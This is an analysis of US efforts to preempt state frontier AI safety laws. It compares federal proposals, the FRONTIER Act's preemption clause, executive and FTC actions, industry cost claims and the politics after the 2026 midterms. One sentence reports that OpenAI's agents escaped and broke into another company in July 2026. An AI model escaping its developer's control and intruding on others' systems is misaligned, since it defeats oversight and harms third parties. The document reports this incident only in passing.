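Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November 2025 President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The published order criticised Colorado's law but did not mention SB 53, which was already law.

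The table compares four proposals for Congress. Details of the June draft come from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and details of the November outline come from Broadband Breakfast and from Lau and colleagues.

| Proposal | What states would lose | For how long | What large frontier developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most regulation of AI | Ten years | Nothing new on safety |
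| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically on how developers build models | Three years | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, undergo outside audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | Publish a framework, report incidents, undergo a yearly audit, with continuing outside review for the very largest |
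| Trahan's outline of a rewrite (November 2026) | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Full text not released | Report more kinds of incident, and face disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models |

Each proposal left more to the states than the one before, except that the July proposal had no end date. The proposals from June onwards also placed substantial duties on developers. This pattern fits better with the view that early state laws help a national standard than with the view that they provoke preemption.

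Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Sponsors had already learned from the 99–1 defeat that a bare moratorium couldn't pass. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had been dismissing the risks. Congress might have started writing safety duties in 2026 even if the states had done nothing.

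### Which federal steps have legal force?

No federal step so far has overridden a state AI law. Trump's executive order comes closest to having an effect, because it binds federal agencies. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme.

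A state that wants the money may therefore drop a bill. Congress used the same kind of coercion to raise the drinking age, but it set that condition itself. The president added this one to a programme that Congress had created, so a state that lost money would have stronger grounds to sue.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC campaigns against preemption, but the president's order relies on lawsuits and funding rather than a claimed power to repeal state laws. A court would still have to agree that a state law was invalid.

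The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 is a request for Congress to act and has no legal force. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced its original act nearly seven weeks before the vote.

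IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* traces the plan for an FTC statement to a leaked draft of the executive order. A federal agency can sometimes override state law by regulation, if Congress has given it the authority. A policy statement only gives the agency's view of existing law, and the FTC's was still a proposal. EPIC told the FTC that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

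The FRONTIER Act would have full legal force if enacted. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

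### What did the federal bills take from the states?

The early laws helped Congress most clearly by providing wording it could reuse. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that lawyers think the frontier provisions of the June draft drew on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The borrowing is easy to see in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and defines catastrophic risk using the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion, along with their phrase "theft by false pretense".

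The yearly compliance audit in Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft resembles the one in Illinois, including the rule that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. But the Illinois law can't have prompted the whole federal effort, because they released the 269-page draft only eight days after the Illinois House voted, and people in Washington had been expecting it for some time.

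State laws also gave the sponsors a reason to act. In an article published with the draft, Obernolte and Trahan cited the need for greater uniformity and preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act copies the states' text but would require developers to report more incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, whereas all three state laws make those incidents reportable only if someone is killed or injured. A developer whose agents escaped and broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would find it much harder under the Act to argue that it had nothing to report.

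The bill also goes beyond the Illinois audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor checks only whether a company complies with the law and its own framework.

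The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has a comparable power. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

The bill carries over one weakness, a fixed compute threshold that becomes outdated as training methods improve. It would also make that weakness harder to fix, because the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it. California's technology department can at least recommend a lower threshold to legislators, who meet every year.

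### How far does Section 9(b) reach?

Section 9(b) is the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. States and cities could not "adopt or enforce" any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer handles catastrophic risks, including its test results;
- outside audits and evaluations related to those risks;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

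States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own AI purchases and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

A court might read the word "new" as exempting laws that states had already passed, or as covering any duty that federal law doesn't impose. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which supports the second reading. But a judge may give more weight to the statute's words than to a sponsor's summary.

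The clause also covers more companies than the bill's safety duties do. The duties start with developers that train models above 10^26 operations, but for preemption, an AI developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. If Michigan required smaller developers to report when their models helped someone make a weapon, Section 9(b) could block that law even though those developers had no federal duty to report anything.

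Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had criticised the June draft for turning a minimum standard into a maximum. It welcomed several changes in the July bill but still opposed the preemption clause. ARI objected that preemption would start immediately, while the federal system of outside review would take years to set up. It also pointed out that the clause had no end date. Fiefia complained at the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, but the July version would keep it in place until Congress changed the law.

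Another critic, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, had opposed the preemption in the June draft. Lori Trahan's office reports that the group now backs the bill because the sponsors narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover. The office was promoting its own bill, but the group's earlier opposition suggests that the narrowing mattered.

### What would happen to the Illinois audit?

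Much depends on the kind of preemption. Suppose a developer has trained a model above the threshold, earns $600 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. It has to comply with the Illinois law, and under the federal bill it would need a yearly audit but not a licensed verification organisation. Suppose the bill becomes law on 1 March 2027. For comparison with a federal floor, suppose instead that Congress keeps the July bill's audit duty and changes only the preemption clause.

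| | No federal law | Section 9(b) as introduced | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit duty | Starts on 1 January 2028 | Void from 1 March 2027 | Survives if it counts as more protective |
| Federal audit duty | None | Developer must hire an auditor by 1 March 2028 | Same |
| Illinois later wants tougher audits | It can require them | It can't | It can require them |
| Who can enforce an audit duty | Illinois | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | They can enforce the federal duty, and Illinois any duty of its own that survives |

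With full preemption, the developer's audit duty would start about two months later than under Illinois law. That is a small loss, and people in other states would benefit. Ohio's attorney general, for example, can't enforce the Illinois law but could opt in and sue over a breach of the federal one. Lori Trahan's office (2026) calls this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers".

The gap would be more serious for safety frameworks. California already requires developers to publish and follow one, but Section 9(b) would end that duty on 1 March 2027. Developers would have until 1 March 2028 to comply with the federal version. For the year in between, no American law specifically on frontier AI would require them to follow their frameworks. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

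Under a federal floor, the outcome depends on how the federal and Illinois laws are compared. Illinois's yearly audit requirement would give way if it didn't count as more protective, and it might not, because the federal one is so similar. Illinois's earlier start date could count in its favor. A court that compared the laws as a whole would also have to weigh the larger federal fines, which can reach $1 million a day for each violation.

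Illinois could settle the matter by requiring more, such as an outside judgement of whether this developer's safeguards were adequate. The federal bill would require that only of much larger companies, so the Illinois law would be clearly stricter. It should survive under a floor, but Section 9(b) would block it.

The November outline doesn't settle who would make these comparisons. Keith describes a simpler arrangement that Butler suggested at the December panel. Congress would make the strongest protections in any state the national minimum and leave any direct conflicts to the courts. If the minimum were that high, few states would have much to add, and companies would get something close to a single rulebook without a federal limit on how far states can go.

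### Would a patchwork cost $600 billion?

The industry's main argument for a ceiling is the cost of complying with many different state laws. Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, would be extra tax revenue. He reasoned that businesses would adopt AI faster without the state laws, and that faster adoption would bring in more tax.

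The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth, and reflects little of what companies spend on lawyers and paperwork. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The total is very sensitive to them. If preemption raised tax revenue by only a quarter as much as Wagener assumed, the saving would fall to about $180 billion. CCIA's members would also benefit from preemption, so an independent estimate would be more persuasive.

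Even if the $600 billion were right, the FRONTIER Act would probably produce little of it. Wagener estimated the effect of preempting state AI laws in general, but Section 9(b) would leave states free to regulate the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI, whose adoption matters most to his forecast. A hospital choosing diagnostic software is unlikely to care whether the developer of the underlying model sends its incident reports to California or to the federal government.

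At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information the sites could use to do it. He said states might also define AI products differently from one another. He warned that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and that some services might leave the strictest states.

These worries are reasonable for online safety and consumer laws but apply much less to the frontier laws. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three states have also copied one another so closely that a company can often comply with all three laws by following the strictest. For instance, a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

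The size of the patchwork is also in dispute, since Hayden's count of state laws that specifically regulate AI developers or users was far below CCIA's count of all AI laws. In 2025, Fiefia told Pluribus News that state legislators were working together because of concern about a patchwork, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Complying with differing state laws could still become more expensive. If Illinois, Michigan and Utah each required a different audit method, following the strictest law would no longer be enough, and a developer might have to pay for three audits of the same model. The case for a national audit standard is therefore stronger than the case for a national reporting deadline.

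### What did the midterms change?

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues give margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Earlier counts from other outlets are consistent with those figures. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) had Democrats ahead 54 to 44 in the Senate the next day, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. The final margin implies Democrats won both. NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) cited an NBC projection of at least 255 House seats. Miller (2026), in *Balance of power latest*, also reports that both chambers changed hands.

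Trahan released her floor version sixteen days after the election. She had faced pressure over preemption since June, when 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The Democrats who chair a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

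No state published results from its frontier law between July and November, so the switch to a floor can't have been a response to evidence that the laws worked. The election gave Trahan's party control of the next House, which probably made her less dependent on Republican votes there.

She would still need Republicans elsewhere. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Trump could then veto the bill. He told the New York Times after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us". If everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, leaving Democrats up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

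A floor also gives companies less reason to support a federal law. Two technology trade associations, BSA and ITIC, backed the June draft, which included a ceiling. A third, NetChoice, broadly supported the draft but complained of its "aggressive auditing regime". If stricter state laws survived, companies would take on new federal duties and still have to follow the Illinois law. Some may prefer to fight state bills one at a time, though that doesn't always work. In May, the trade association CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's broad AI bill, but he signed it.

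Preemption therefore makes a federal law attractive to the industry but leads many Democrats to oppose it. A similar dispute stopped Congress from passing a data-breach law for two decades. The trade-off can split people who want regulation. Bullock, for example, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written.

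### Where the governors stand

On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress for a national AI framework. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks, while states keep the power to protect consumers, workers and children in areas they already regulate.

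The governors' position gives the state frontier laws only limited support. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is clearly a national risk, so their division of responsibilities could leave the subject of SB 53 to the federal government. Section 9(b) would do nearly the same. But their position is also compatible with a federal floor, since Washington could lead on catastrophic risk without forbidding states to go further.

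More states may pass frontier AI laws before Congress decides on a national standard. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. Each new law would give companies another reason to want a national rule, but it would also leave more state officials with a law to defend.

At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The early state laws may have made Congress feel less urgency, but there is little evidence of that so far. Obernolte and Trahan moved most of the June draft's other contents, such as research funding and education, into eleven separate bills. The House Science Committee approved those bills in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor either. California had not already passed similar measures, so Congress's ordinary slowness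 is at least as good an explanation for the delay as the early state laws.
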